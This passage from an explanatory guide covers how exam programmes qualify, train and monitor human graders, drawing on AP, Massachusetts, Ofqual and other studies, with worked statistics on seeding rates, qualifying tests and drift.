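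The better rule depends on how easily an organiser can replace a good grader. An essay programme that recruits thousands of people can manage without a few good graders. A panel that needs 12 specialists in a narrow field probably cannot, and would do better to allow a retake with a higher pass mark, or to give a second set to everyone who fails and judge them on all 20 responses.

These figures ignore the retraining between attempts. If retraining works, some graders who pass the second time will have improved enough to qualify, and the retake is less lenient than the table suggests. A grader with a lasting misunderstanding may miss the same kind of response in both sets, so the attempts would not be independent. If the second set is easier or harder than the first, the retake also changes the standard.

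Graders near the pass mark are the hardest to classify. Someone who is right 70% of the time has a 65% chance of passing one set of ten. Two such sets would give this person the same result only 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. McCaffrey and colleagues advise programmes to estimate this decision consistency. An organiser can do so by giving a few graders both sets, whatever their result on the first.

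A scoring leader who is right only 70% of the time would still get at least eight out of ten with probability 0.38, so the standard for leaders is less demanding than it looks. In Massachusetts, a leader's score replaces the grader's when the two differ. Because there are few leaders and their errors do more damage than graders' errors, leaders should be the first to get a longer test.

A test is stricter if graders must pass on two qualities. If errors on the two are unrelated, a grader who is right 80% of the time on each has a 0.77 probability of passing both on one set, and a grader who is right 60% of the time has a 0.15 probability. In practice, a grader who is careless about one quality tends to be careless about the other, so the true probabilities are probably closer to those for a single quality.

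### Whether the test predicts later accuracy

The arithmetic shows how well a test measures a grader's accuracy on responses like those in the test, but not whether that accuracy carries over to later grading. Ricker-Pedley (2011) studied that question in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*. Forty-five graders scored a 75-response qualifying test and then another 100 responses that stood in for live work. All the responses were to one retired essay question from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and had correct scores settled in advance.

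Graders who were more accurate on the test were also more accurate on the 100 responses. Longer tests were more reliable and correlated more strongly with later exact agreement, but even tests of ten responses correlated reasonably well with it. In 87% of cases, a test of ten classified a grader the same way as the full 75 responses did.

With 45 graders, 87% agreement means that about six got different results on the short and long tests. Whether 87% is good depends on how many graders passed the long test. If 40 had passed, simply passing everyone would have matched its results 89% of the time. The short tests may also have reused some of the 75 responses, which would make the results agree more often than those from separate tests. The study supports using a short test to find clearly weak graders, but not relying on it for close decisions.

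Ricker-Pedley also tried a stricter rule that failed graders for any discrepant score. Results under this rule correlated better with later exact agreement, but the rule made the shorter tests much worse at classifying graders.

This is probably because discrepant scores are rare. A grader who gives one on 2% of responses has an 82% chance of getting through ten responses without one, but only a 22% chance of getting through 75. A test that allows no discrepant scores therefore becomes harder to pass as it gets longer, so a long test should limit their percentage instead.

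A ten-response test can allow no discrepant scores, as in the 11-state programme, or one, as in Massachusetts. A grader who is discrepant on 2% of responses has an 82% chance of meeting the first limit and a 98% chance of meeting the second. For a grader who is discrepant on 10%, the chances are 35% and 74%. The stricter limit rejects more of the poor graders, but also nearly one in five of the careful ones on each attempt.

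A discrepant score during qualifying is still a useful warning. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* followed 1,329 working graders through 644,670 scores on seeded responses. Their scores differed from the agreed score by about 0.16 points on average. Graders who had given a discrepant score while qualifying were later off by 0.02 points more than others with the same rate of exact matches, so their errors were about an eighth larger. They had all eventually passed, often on the second set. An organiser with a short test could allow one discrepant score, ask the grader to explain it, and back-read more of that grader's early work.

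In the same study, the share of test responses a grader matched exactly predicted very little about later accuracy. Graders who matched ten percentage points more of the test responses were later closer to the agreed scores by about 0.01 points at most. Grading experience, level of education and current work as a teacher predicted nothing, though every grader had at least a four-year degree. On this evidence, a short test is a weak predictor of accuracy, but a better one than a grader's experience, education or current job.

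### Graders who fail never grade

The test in the 11-state programme could still have been useful despite its weak prediction, because the data covered only graders who had passed. Those who got four or five out of ten on both sets never scored a live response, so nobody knows how badly they would have done. Statisticians call this restriction of range. It makes a test look less predictive than it is, because the people who pass differ less from one another than the people who applied.

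The study also found that differences between graders accounted for only 3% of the variation in accuracy. The test may have worked by removing the inaccurate graders. Alternatively, training may have made nearly everyone equally accurate, and the test may have removed people more or less at random. Data on only the graders who passed cannot show which explanation is right.

One remedy that McCaffrey and colleagues suggest is a statistical correction, such as those Thorndike published in 1949. The standard formula for selection on a test score is:

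**corrected correlation = rk ÷ √(1 − r² + r²k²)**

Here r is the correlation between test scores and later accuracy among those who passed, and k is the standard deviation of test scores among everyone who took the test, divided by the standard deviation among those who passed. If r is 0.3 and k is 2, the corrected correlation is 0.53. The formula assumes that the relation between test score and later accuracy is the same straight line below the pass mark as above it, but nobody has observed the relation below the pass mark.

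The other remedy is to observe it in a special study, where graders who fail the test also score under live conditions and the researchers combine their results with those of graders who passed. This costs money, and the failed graders' scores should not count towards anyone's result. Ricker-Pedley did something similar by having all 45 graders score the 100 responses, but under more controlled conditions than live grading. Ricker-Pedley wanted further work on pass marks and realistic settings.

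A small panel can run a similar check on its qualifying test at little cost. If three of 15 specialists fail, the organiser can pay them to grade a few responses that others have already graded. Three people are too few for a useful correlation, but if they grade as well as everyone else, the test or its answer key needs review.

### What a pass does not guarantee

Graders are likely to be most careful during a qualifying test, because they know their job depends on it, and may be less careful afterwards. In the 11-state programme, individual graders' accuracy varied considerably from day to day, although the average barely changed. Evening shifts were slightly less accurate than day shifts. Repeating the test can catch some lapses, though Wendler and colleagues suggest that experienced graders may not need it every day.

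A pass also does not show that a grader can handle kinds of response missing from the test. Differences between responses accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy in the 11-state study, far more than differences between graders. A set of ten clear examples leaves out most of what makes a response hard to score. The gap is sometimes deliberate, as in the MCAS specifications, which let bilingual graders of high school mathematics qualify on the English version of a question and then score answers in Spanish as well. These graders must know enough Spanish to do the job, but the qualifying test does not show whether they apply the rubric equally well in both languages.

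The most serious problem for expert panels is a key that is wrong or open to dispute. Suppose the panel misjudged one of the ten responses, and a grader who is right 80% of the time on the other nine always scores this one correctly. The grader must now match the key on seven of those nine to pass, and the chance of passing drops from 0.88 to 0.74. With two wrong keys, it drops to 0.50. A grader who makes the same mistakes as the panel isn't penalised, so the test favours agreement with the panel over accuracy.

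*Rater Certification Tests* (Attali, 2019) treats these tests as measuring instruments whose own quality needs checking. Before announcing results, the panel should reread any test response that most candidates scored wrongly, as it does with practice responses. With a panel of specialists, the organiser should also ask candidates for a sentence or two of reasons with every score. A candidate who misses the agreed score but points to an error that the panel overlooked should not fail for it, and the panel should correct the agreed score before the next candidate takes the test.

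## Grading in one room or online

Graders can train, qualify and score together in one place, or do all of this from home. The Advanced Placement (AP) programme, an American scheme of college-level courses and examinations for high school students, uses both arrangements. Every June, high school teachers and college faculty score the students' written answers at an event called the AP Reading.

College Board's *AP Reading 2025 Is Under Way* (2025) reports that more than 30,000 graders, over 5,000 of them new, were due to score about 25 million responses in 2025. College Board's later summary, *2025 AP Exams* (2025), gives more than 31,000 graders and more than 20 million responses. These figures work out to roughly 650 to 830 responses per grader. College Transitions' *When Do AP Scores Come Out in 2026* lists five sites for 2026 and again puts the workforce at roughly 30,000.

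### How the AP Reading works

Each subject has a chief reader, a senior college academic who runs the scoring and approves the rubrics. Question leaders evaluate the table leaders, who train and monitor the graders at their tables and also score responses. Alan Feldman, a table leader in psychology since 2004, described these roles to The Glen Echo, a school newspaper.

Table leaders arrive a few days early and read a few hundred sample essays to test the rubric. Feldman says students often give correct answers that the leaders did not expect, and the leaders have to decide which earn credit. The leaders of each subject also choose benchmark samples, AP's name for anchors. The graders therefore train under people who helped settle the standard and can explain it.

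Graders usually spend a full day learning the rubric, according to College Board's *First-Hand View* (2025). In psychology, Feldman says, they must then score 18 sample essays to the official standard, and those who don't manage it within three attempts leave the Reading. Massey (2026), a first-time grader of AP Literature in Cincinnati, sat at a table of eight graders and one leader. Nearly all the others had graded before. The leader was there to explain any score Massey doubted, and the graders also asked one another quick questions.

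Some AP rules are hard to learn from a written description alone. Feldman gives the example of the "floater point", which a grader may award to a borderline answer if it also contains correct information that the question did not ask for. Graders can apply this rule consistently only if they agree on which answers are borderline, and a table leader can show them examples.

Much of the training now takes place on a computer. ETS's *Frequently Asked Questions About General AP Reading Information* describes a course that all graders must take. Graders study the question and scoring guidelines, work through self-paced modules, and review benchmark responses. They then score practice responses and read the scoring leaders' reasons for the correct scores. Finally, they score a pre-scored calibration set, and a scoring leader coaches them individually on their results. They can repeat any part of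 the course during the Reading.

Under College Board's *2024 AP Reading Schedule*, graders at the sites and at home all scored by computer, and only the leaders' preparatory meetings had to take place at the sites. Home scoring is now open to graders in every subject, according to College Board's *Become an AP Reader*. The published totals combine the two groups, so they do not show how much of the work each group does. Both groups earn $30 an hour, including training time, but graders at the sites cost more because College Board also pays for their travel, lodging and meals.

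### Accuracy, speed and cost

Where graders work and how they train are separate choices. Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers (2010), in *The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Distributed Online, Regional Online, and Regional Face-to-Face*, tested both with 120 experienced essay graders in three matched groups of 40. One group trained online and graded at home, another trained online at a scoring centre and graded there, and the third trained face to face at a centre. All scored the same 400 essays on computers, using a four-point scale.

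| Training and place of work | Training time | Time to score 400 essays | Exact match with consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, at home | 3.4 hours | 15.0 hours | 57% |
| Online, at a centre | 4.8 hours | 18.8 hours | 58% |
| Face to face, at a centre | 12.0 hours | 17.4 hours | 57% |

The groups were almost equally accurate. The margin of error on the difference between the home and face-to-face groups is about three percentage points, so working at home is unlikely to cause a large loss of accuracy. But the trainer in the face-to-face group had to explain scores with the same written annotations that the online graders read. This made the comparison fairer but limited what a good trainer could add.

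Online training was much faster. Training and scoring together took the home graders about 18 hours and the face-to-face graders about 29. At AP's hourly rate, those hours would cost about $550 and $880 per grader, excluding travel. The difference in training time may be unusually large, because all 40 face-to-face graders attended one session and moved at the pace of the slowest. In Raczynski's experiment, group training took only 50% longer than self-study.

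Here too, passing a short qualifying test did not guarantee accurate grading. About 98% of the graders reached 70% exact agreement on at least one of three sets of ten essays, but the average grader then matched the consensus on fewer than 60% of the 400 essays.

AlphaPlus Consultancy's *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a review for England's examinations regulator, describes a 2005 study by Vickers and Nichols in which 63 graders scored more than 35,000 responses to a reading question. Graders trained online were about as accurate as those trained face to face, and scored about 10% more responses in the same time.

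### Whether graders need a meeting

British examination boards traditionally called graders to a meeting where a senior examiner explained the marking scheme and the group discussed sample answers. Two randomized experiments tested whether graders needed the meeting.

Chamberlain and Taylor (2011), in *Online or face-to-face*, assigned 89 experienced graders to train either online or in person. The graders scored 30 history papers before training and 30 afterwards. Both groups became more accurate and more consistent, by similar amounts. Their grading was already good before training, so neither method had much room to outperform the other.

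In the other experiment, Raikes, Fidler and Gill (2010, *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking*) recruited 24 psychology graders, half of them new to examining. Everyone read guidance, scored practice answers and received a telephone call from a senior grader about their scoring. Half also attended a meeting. The meeting made graders slightly more accurate on two-mark questions, but on essays the new graders who did not attend improved more. On one four-mark question, training made graders less accurate, and the meeting reduced the new graders' accuracy further.

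Raikes and his co-workers called the benefit of the meeting "variable, small and questionable". But the essays in their study were factual and the marking scheme was prescriptive, which left less to discuss than in many expert tasks. A single senior grader had also set the correct scores for each type of question. More importantly, the graders who missed the meeting still discussed their scores by telephone. The experiment therefore suggests that individual conversations can replace a meeting, but not that graders can do without conversation.

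Experienced graders may also do well online because they learned the standard at meetings in earlier years. AlphaPlus Consultancy warns that their shared understanding could weaken if the meetings stopped for good. That understanding could instead improve as graders got used to the new method. A one-off experiment cannot show which would happen.

Studies of new graders avoid some of this problem. Knoch, Fairbairn and Huisman (2015), in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Training Aptis Raters Online*, followed 25 people learning to grade Aptis, the British Council's English test. Twelve trained online and 13 attended a workshop in London. The two groups graded writing similarly, but the online graders agreed less with one another on speaking. Depending on the task, 61% to 75% of the online graders' scores matched their group's most common score, compared with 73% to 84% of the workshop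 graders' scores.

The online training may not have caused this difference. The researchers grouped people by availability, and more of the workshop group already knew the test. The workshop group also learned to use the scoring software before the final scoring exercise, while the online group learned it afterwards. The study measured only agreement within each group, not accuracy, because the correct scores were not available.

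*Evaluating the relative effectiveness of online and face-to-face training for new writing raters* (Knoch, Fairbairn and colleagues, 2018) found no significant difference between the live grading of new graders trained online and those trained in person over their first five months. *Re-training writing raters online* (Knoch, Read and von Randow, 2007), a smaller study of retraining, found that both methods brought graders closer together in severity, with perhaps a slight advantage for the online group. Organisers of writing tests can therefore train new graders online with some confidence, but should check more carefully if the graders will be grading speech.

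### How a table spreads its own habits

Graders at the same table can settle a question in a minute and apply the answer to everything they score afterwards. But their answer may be wrong or differ from the one reached at the next table.

In *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems*, Baird, Meadows and colleagues (2017) looked for such differences among 567 graders of A-levels, the exams English students usually take at 18. The graders trained face to face in 110 teams of about five, each with a supervisor. A principal examiner explained the marking scheme to everyone, and the teams then discussed sample answers whose correct scores they knew. Afterwards, each grader scored five papers whose correct scores the principal examiner had already set.

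After allowing for the type of rubric, differences between teams accounted for 16% of the remaining variation in accuracy, and differences between graders within a team accounted for 6%. The researchers concluded that supervisors had created local scoring cultures during the discussions, even though every team had the same official scores. The researchers had no scores from before the training, so some teams may have been more accurate from the start. Still, it is hard to explain why accuracy would vary so much more between teams than within them if the discussions had no effect.

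Supervisors have trouble noticing such a habit because they probably share it. When Baird and her co-workers used the supervisors' scores as the reference instead of the principal examiner's, the variation between teams was less than half as large. Those running a large examination should therefore compare tables on responses that someone outside the tables has scored.

At the AP Reading's average rate, a table of eight scores between 5,000 and 7,000 responses, so one mistaken ruling on the first morning could affect many students. Table leaders can reduce this risk by writing down each new ruling and sending it to the question leader, who can correct it or pass it on to every table. This takes longer than answering on the spot, but it lets graders at other tables apply the same ruling.

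### What a platform records and what it hides

An online platform gives every grader the same examples and explanations, which removes one source of local grading habits. If an explanation is wrong, every grader learns the same mistake, so the leaders need to test the training modules before the whole panel uses them.

A platform can also assign responses at random. If it does, all graders should see work of about the same average quality, and a grader whose average score is unusually low is probably severe. The precision of this comparison depends on the number of responses:

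**standard error of a grader's average = standard deviation of scores ÷ √(number of responses)**

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of one point and a grader is 0.3 points too severe. After 400 responses, the standard error of the grader's average score is 0.05 points, so the severity is easy to detect. After ten responses, the standard error is 0.32 points, and a low average may only mean that the grader received weaker work. On a small panel, random assignment is still fair to the test takers, but finding the severe graders requires two graders to score some of the same responses, as in clinical examinations.

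An organiser can get these benefits whether graders work at home or in a convention centre, because a computer in either place can assign responses at random and record every score and the time it took. The organiser is therefore choosing whether graders should also have people around them while they use the platform.

On a platform, the leader mainly loses the chance to see a grader hesitate. A grader who guesses the correct score on a practice response produces the same record as one who understood it. In a room, the leader may notice a puzzled expression or overhear a doubtful remark. Supervisors' notes in the study by Wolfe and colleagues suggest that face-to-face graders asked for help more often and asked more about the writing itself, while home graders were more likely to ask about practical arrangements. The notes were informal, and the extra questions did not make the face-to-face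 group more accurate.

England's examinations regulator, Ofqual, surveyed 12,681 graders about their online training. Morin, Holmes and Black report in *Online standardisation* that most were happy with it and valued the flexibility, but missed meeting colleagues and discussing the marking scheme in depth. Fewer than half said they could see clear reasons for the correct scores on practice answers. Graders also tended to read the reasons only when their own score was wrong, so someone who reached the right score for the wrong reason might never find out. A third did not feel confident when live grading began, though the survey had no comparable figure for graders trained at meetings.

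The platform could make graders' doubts easier to see by asking for a confidence rating and a short reason with every practice score, and by showing the panel's explanation even when the score is correct. A leader could then call the graders who were unsure or gave a poor reason, without waiting for them to ask for help.

Graders' dislike of working alone seems to be a fairly weak argument against an online platform. More than 97% of graders in a 2008 pilot by Billington and Davenport, cited by Morin and colleagues, found online training isolating. But AlphaPlus Consultancy found no clear relation between how much graders liked their training and how much it improved their scoring. Isolation could still matter if it made people quit, especially on a panel whose members are hard to replace. *Carry on examining*, a study of British graders, found no significant difference in intentions to continue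 between those who had trained online, face to face or both ways.

### Moving a panel of specialists online

Online grading best suits large numbers of short responses with a settled rubric and graders who know the standard. Most of the graders' questions will already have been answered, and working online saves a lot of travel and training time. Grading in one room is more useful when the rubric is new and graders keep finding responses that nobody foresaw.

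A specialist panel often has a new rubric, but bringing its members together is expensive and may exclude some of the best-qualified people. The Aptis researchers could train an online group spread from Kenya to Venezuela, while their workshop group came mostly from Britain. Responses are easier to keep confidential in one room, because organisers can ban phones, as the AP Reading does, and prevent graders from copying responses.

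None of the comparisons above tested experts who spend an hour on each response, so the effect of moving such a panel online is uncertain. The greatest loss would probably be unplanned discussion between experts in different fields. A statistician who doubts one step in a biology report can ask the biologist across the table, but may not arrange a call about it. The panel would also find it harder to notice that several members share a doubt, which is often the first sign of a fault in the rubric.

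Video meetings can replace some of this discussion. The research that AlphaPlus Consultancy reviewed suggests they work better when everyone can see the same document on a shared screen, though users still rated face-to-face meetings higher for sharing information. It also recommends that remote teams meet in person occasionally to build trust and a common understanding.

A sensible compromise is to bring specialists together to score the first few responses and settle the rubric, then let them grade at home, since most of the remaining work is silent reading. At home, they need a shared log of questions and rulings, and regular calls to discuss the difficult questions.

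Rulings also need different treatment when each response takes an hour to grade. An AP grader who learns of a new ruling on the first day can apply it to hundreds of later responses. A specialist with ten reports to grade may have finished six before a colleague raises a problem that needs a ruling. The organiser must then ask everyone to check the scores they have already given, and the log should list which ones changed.

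## Checking graders while they grade

A grader who passed the qualifying test can still misapply the rubric a few days later, during live grading. Examinations use three main checks to catch this.

| Check | How it works | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded responses | The grader unknowingly scores a response that already has an agreed score | Accuracy | The agreed score may be wrong |
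| Back-reading | A leader rescores some of the grader's live work | Agreement with one leader | The leader may be wrong, or influenced by the first score |
| Double grading | Two graders independently score the same live response | Agreement with another grader | Both may make the same mistake |

### Seeded responses

Most English exam boards use seeding when graders work on screen, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026). Some of the responses a grader receives already have an agreed mark, and the grader's mark must fall within a set tolerance of it. The student receives the agreed mark whatever the grader gives. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016), in *Marking consistency metrics*, put the typical seeding rate at about 5% of a grader's work.

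Seeding can show whether a whole pool of graders is too severe or too lenient. In 2015, graders gave about 2.2 million marks to seeded physics answers. They matched the agreed mark 94.7% of the time, marked too low 2.7% of the time and marked too high 2.6% of the time. As a group, they were about as severe as the senior examiners who set the agreed marks. Physics is a favourable case because most of its questions are fairly objective and carry six marks or fewer. Across all subjects, graders matched the agreed mark less often on questions with more marks.

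These results depend on the agreed marks being right, and the English boards kept no formal record of who had set each one. The results may also make grading look more accurate than it is, because some graders may have known the agreed mark in advance. Rhead and his co-authors warn that people who helped set a mark may later be given the same response as a seed, and that graders who receive feedback on a seed may remember it if they see it again.

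The choice of seeds also affects how accurate the grading looks. In Massachusetts, supervisors picked "solid" examples from live work, which are probably easier to score than the average response and so make the grading look better than it is. Too many hard seeds would have the opposite effect. Rhead and colleagues recommend seeds from the whole mark range, including zero and full marks.

### Back-reading

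Some programmes cannot insert seeds into live work, and McCaffrey and colleagues note that these programmes rely heavily on back-reading. Back-reading needs no pre-scored responses, and a leader who reads a grader's actual work can often see what the grader misunderstood.

But a leader's mistakes can spread. Suppose a leader scores every response one point too low and rescores an accurate grader's work. The leader will record an error on every response and may persuade the grader to score lower. Where the leader's score replaces the grader's, as in Massachusetts, the test takers lose a point. So leaders need to be checked too, with seeded responses or by having someone more senior rescore their work.

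Seeing the first score may also influence the leader. Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, had two senior examiners re-mark 200 scripts, half of which still showed the original marks and comments. Removing the marks and comments considerably changed how closely the examiners agreed with each other and with the original marks. Crisp and Johnson (2005), in *The use of annotations in examination marking*, quote a later author's conclusion from this experiment that the second examiner takes the first one's choice into account. A Cambridge Assessment study, *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, reports that two examiners agree more when the second knows how the first marked. It suggests that the first examiner's notes may help the second find the best mark, or that the first mark may sway them.

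Leaders can use a grader's notes without letting them influence their own score if they enter that score before looking at the grader's score and comments.

Back-reading takes a lot of leaders' time. The MCAS specifications for 2017 required at least 10 rescored responses per grader in a full day for some tests, and allowed up to 11 graders per leader, so a leader with 11 graders would have to rescore at least 110 responses a day. Concentrating on graders who have done badly on seeded responses is more efficient. However, the agreement rate will then be lower than in a random sample, so organisers should not use it to judge the whole pool.

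### Double grading

State testing programmes in the United States typically double-grade 10% to 20% of responses, according to Palermo's *The Quest for Consistency*. Agreement between graders should normally be lower than their accuracy, because either grader can be wrong. Suppose two graders are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent and equally likely to be one point too high or too low. Both are right on 64% of responses and make the same error on another 2%, so they agree 66% of the time. If graders agree with each other as often as they match the agreed scores on the seeds, they may share a misunderstanding, or the seeds may be harder than live work.

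Double grading only a sample of answers can be unfair if the second grading changes scores. Palermo gives the example of two students whose answers are equally good. One answer receives a 0 and a 1 from two graders, and a supervisor decides on 1. The other has only one grader, who gives it a 0, and nobody reviews it.

The 2017 Massachusetts rules had this problem in grades 3 to 8. A second grader scored 10% of responses, and when the two scores were one point apart, the student received the higher one. If two graders differ by one point on a quarter of responses, this rule raises the average score of double-graded work by an eighth of a point.

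Palermo's solution is either to grade every response twice or to use the sample only to measure consistency. If two scores are so far apart that one must be wrong, staff can cancel them and have the response graded again. This still gives the sampled students a second chance that others do not get, but it does not systematically raise their scores.

### How much checking, and when to investigate

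McCaffrey and his co-authors illustrate the choices with two hypothetical programmes, one that scores essays all year with an experienced pool of graders and another that scores short answers for three weeks a year.

| | Experienced pool | Intermittent pool |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded responses | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 |
| Graders per leader | 12 | 6 |
| Double-graded responses | 5% | All |
| Review of the whole pool | Monthly | Daily |
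| Weighted kappa for accuracy that triggers an investigation | Outside 0.78–0.85 | Below 0.80 |
| Weighted kappa for agreement that triggers an investigation | Outside 0.73–0.83 | Below 0.75 |

Closer checking of the intermittent pool makes sense because its leaders know less about their graders and have only three weeks to find a problem. The lower threshold for agreement is also reasonable, since both graders' errors affect agreement. But organisers should consider their own scale before copying these numbers. The intermittent pool's scales have only two or three possible scores, which tends to lower weighted kappa, so 0.80 is harder to reach there than it would be for essays.

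The limits for the experienced pool are the range of its own monthly results over the previous two years. They can reveal a change in grading, but a pool that has always graded badly would stay within them.

Results for the whole pool can also hide a few poor graders. If 95 graders are right 80% of the time and five are right 60% of the time, the pool's accuracy is still 79%, so organisers need a minimum for each grader as well. For most of its seeded questions in 2017, Massachusetts required each grader to score at least 80% of seeds exactly right when there were three possible scores, 70% when there were four and 65% when there were five.

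### How long it takes to detect a poor grader

A grader's results on a few seeded responses depend heavily on luck. The standard error shows how far the measured accuracy typically falls from the true accuracy:

**standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

Here p is the grader's true accuracy, as a proportion, and n is the number of seeded responses. A grader who is right 80% of the time and sees 10 seeds a day has a standard error of 13 percentage points after one day. A score of 60% that day is less than two standard errors below 80%, so it could easily be bad luck. After five days, the standard error is 6 points, and 60% would be a clear sign of a problem.

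The table shows what happens if an organiser flags every grader who matches fewer than 70% of the seeds.

| Days | Seeds | Standard error at 80% accuracy | Chance of flagging a grader who is right 80% of the time | Chance of missing a grader who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 points | 12% | 38% |
| 2 | 20 | 9 points | 9% | 25% |
| 3 | 30 | 7 points | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | 50 | 6 points | 3% | 10% |

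These figures hold only if the grader's accuracy stays the same throughout. If it drops from 80% to 60% after five days, the average over the first ten days will still be about 70%. Averaging only the latest 30 or 50 seeds will show the decline sooner.

The seeding rate follows from how precise the estimate must be and how quickly the organiser needs it:

**seeding rate = seeds needed ÷ responses graded in the time allowed**

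Measuring a grader's accuracy with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 64 seeds if the accuracy is 80%. A grader who scores 200 responses a day will score 64 seeds in five days if 6.4% of the responses are seeds, or in two days if 16% are.

Waiting also lets wrong scores accumulate. If 10 of the 200 daily responses are seeds, a grader whose accuracy has dropped from 80% to 60% will give about 190 more wrong scores in five days. Massachusetts dealt with this in its 2017 plan for its own questions by seeding more heavily at the start. The rate for English was 6% on the first two days and 4% afterwards, and for mathematics it was 3% and then 2%. These low rates were enough because the work was quick. A grader who scored 60 mathematics answers an hour would see about 12 seeds a day at a rate of 3%. When each response takes an hour to grade, even 10 seeds would take more than a full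 working day.

### What predicts accuracy

Results from seeded responses also help researchers see why some scores are less accurate. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, the 2022 study of 1,329 graders in 11 states and territories, covered 15,087 different seeded responses. The programme used seeds for 5% of its grading and double-graded 15% of responses. The study measured how far each score was from the agreed score and estimated how much of the variation came from each source.

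| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Teams of graders | 0.7% |
| Questions | 2.9% |
| Individual graders | 2.9% |
| Individual responses | 22.1% |
| Unexplained | 71.4% |

It is still worth checking individual graders, because some were more accurate than others. Differences between graders explain only a small share of the variation in single scores because whether a grader gets one particular response right is largely unpredictable. The average error was about 0.16 points per response. The study estimates that a grader one standard deviation better than average would be off by about 0.10 points, and one equally far below average by about 0.22. With an average of 485 seeded scores per grader, the study could identify 273 graders as more accurate than average and 221 as less accurate.

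Because responses account for a large share of the variation in accuracy, a grader can look inaccurate after an unlucky run of hard seeds. Organisers can reduce this problem by comparing each grader with others who scored the same seeds.

Responses with more varied sentences and more sophisticated vocabulary were harder to score. Errors were also 0.044 points larger on writing tasks than on research tasks. The author suggests that this was partly because each research question had its own rubric, while the writing rubrics were general. Errors were 0.025 points larger on work by the youngest students, in grades 3 to 5, than on work from grades 6 to 8. But the features that the study measured explained only 13% of the differences in how hard responses were to score.

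Graders at home and at scoring centres were similarly accurate, and experience and education made no difference to accuracy. The study concludes that programmes would gain more from improving how graders handle difficult responses than from selecting graders more strictly. This is plausible for short answers, but every grader in the data had a four-year degree and had passed a qualifying test, so the results do not show that anyone could do the job. They also come from one year of one programme. The author works for Measurement Incorporated, a testing company that could save money if states relaxed their hiring rules.

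### When most graders miss the same response

A single grader who misses a seed is probably wrong, but if most of the pool misses it, the agreed score or the rubric may be at fault. Suppose 50 graders score a response whose agreed score is 4. Only 12 give it a 4 and 34 give it a 3, although the same graders match the agreed score on about 80% of other seeds. Chance cannot plausibly explain so few matches, so the organiser should investigate the response before retraining anyone.

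When graders' scores differ from the agreed one, the pattern of their scores helps to find the cause. If their most common score is not the agreed one, as in this example, Rhead and his co-authors accept that the agreed score may be wrong. If the scores are spread over several values, the rubric may be vague or the response may fall between two scores. If nearly all the differing scores come from one table, its leader may have ruled wrongly.

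An expert should then score the response again without seeing the agreed score or the graders' scores. If the agreed score was wrong, staff need to correct it, recalculate every grader's accuracy and withdraw any warnings that depended on it. One wrong agreed score in 10 seeded responses can lower a grader's measured accuracy from 80% to 72%.

If the agreed score was right, the whole pool has probably misunderstood something. McCaffrey and his colleagues suggest giving everyone a new training set when graders have trouble telling two scores apart. The organiser should also look for similar responses that graders have already scored, because the same mistake will have affected those scores.

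### What to do after a flag

The usual sequence is feedback, retraining and removal. The 2017 rules for Massachusetts's own English and mathematics questions in grades 3 to 8 show how this can work:

1. The grader receives a warning if accuracy is below the minimum after at least 10 seeds.
2. If there is no improvement after five more seeds, the software locks the grader out and presents a new set of 10 pre-scored responses.
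3. A grader who passes this set returns to live work, and the software checks accuracy again after every 10 seeds.
4. A grader who falls below the minimum again leaves the project, and staff cancel all of that grader's scores.

In Massachusetts, a computer now gives essays in these grades their first score and people check 10% of the responses, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. The older sequence is still a useful model for human graders, but its last step can be too harsh. If each check used only the latest 10 seeds and the minimum were 70%, a grader who is right 80% of the time would have a 72% chance of failing at least one of ten checks. A short run of misses is a good reason to talk to a grader or back-read more of their work, but removal should depend on a longer record.

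The organiser must also decide what to do with scores the grader has already given. WJEC, a Welsh exam board, lists three options in its marking process: accept the marks, adjust some or all of them, or have a senior examiner re-mark the work. Adjustment suits a grader who is consistently severe or lenient, while inconsistent scores need re-marking. English boards do not always discard the earlier marks of a grader they have stopped. Ofqual's *Quality of marking*, a guide to the data that boards submit, allows for cases where those marks still went to students.

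Cancelling every score is the safest choice, but a grader who scores 390 responses a day for eight days leaves more than 3,000 to regrade. The organiser could instead back-read a sample from each day, working backwards from the most recent, until the work is clearly accurate, and then regrade everything scored since then. The new graders should not see the cancelled scores. Massachusetts hid them by returning the responses to the general queue, where they looked like any other ungraded work.

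McCaffrey and his co-authors consider it less risky to dismiss a good grader than to hire a bad one. The opposite may be true for a small panel of specialists. Keeping a severe but consistent specialist and adjusting the scores may be better than leaving that part of the grading to someone who knows the subject less well.

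## Drift and recalibration

A grader who was accurate on Monday may apply a different standard by Friday, and a whole panel can change together. Organisers can detect drift only by comparing scores from different times. They compare early and late scores within a day's session, and scores from different days or weeks of one grading period. They also need to know whether graders are giving a 4 for the same quality of work as last year, because a change in the graders could otherwise look like a change in the test takers.

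### One grader or the whole panel

Ordinary checks will probably detect one grader becoming more severe, because that grader's scores begin to differ from everyone else's, but if the whole panel becomes more severe, agreement between graders can stay the same. Suppose graders agree on 66% of double-graded responses, and in the second week they all start to expect two examples before they will give a 3. Responses with one example now get a 2 from both graders instead of a 3. Agreement is still 66%, but people who gave one example score a point lower if they were graded in the second week.

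| Check | One grader becomes more severe | The whole panel becomes more severe |
|---|---|---|
| Double grading | The grader agrees less often with others | Agreement can stay the same |
| Back-reading | The leader's scores are higher than the grader's | The leader sees no problem if the leader has shifted too |
| Seeded responses with scores agreed before grading began | The grader scores below the agreed scores | Nearly everyone scores below the agreed scores |
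| Seeded responses picked from recent live work | The grader scores below the agreed scores | The agreed scores may contain the same shift |

Some of the seeded responses should date from before live grading, even if leaders add newer ones later. The panel's daily average is a useful extra check when a computer assigns responses at random from the whole examination. If the responses arrive in batches, a falling average may mean only that the later batches are weaker.

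### How much graders drift

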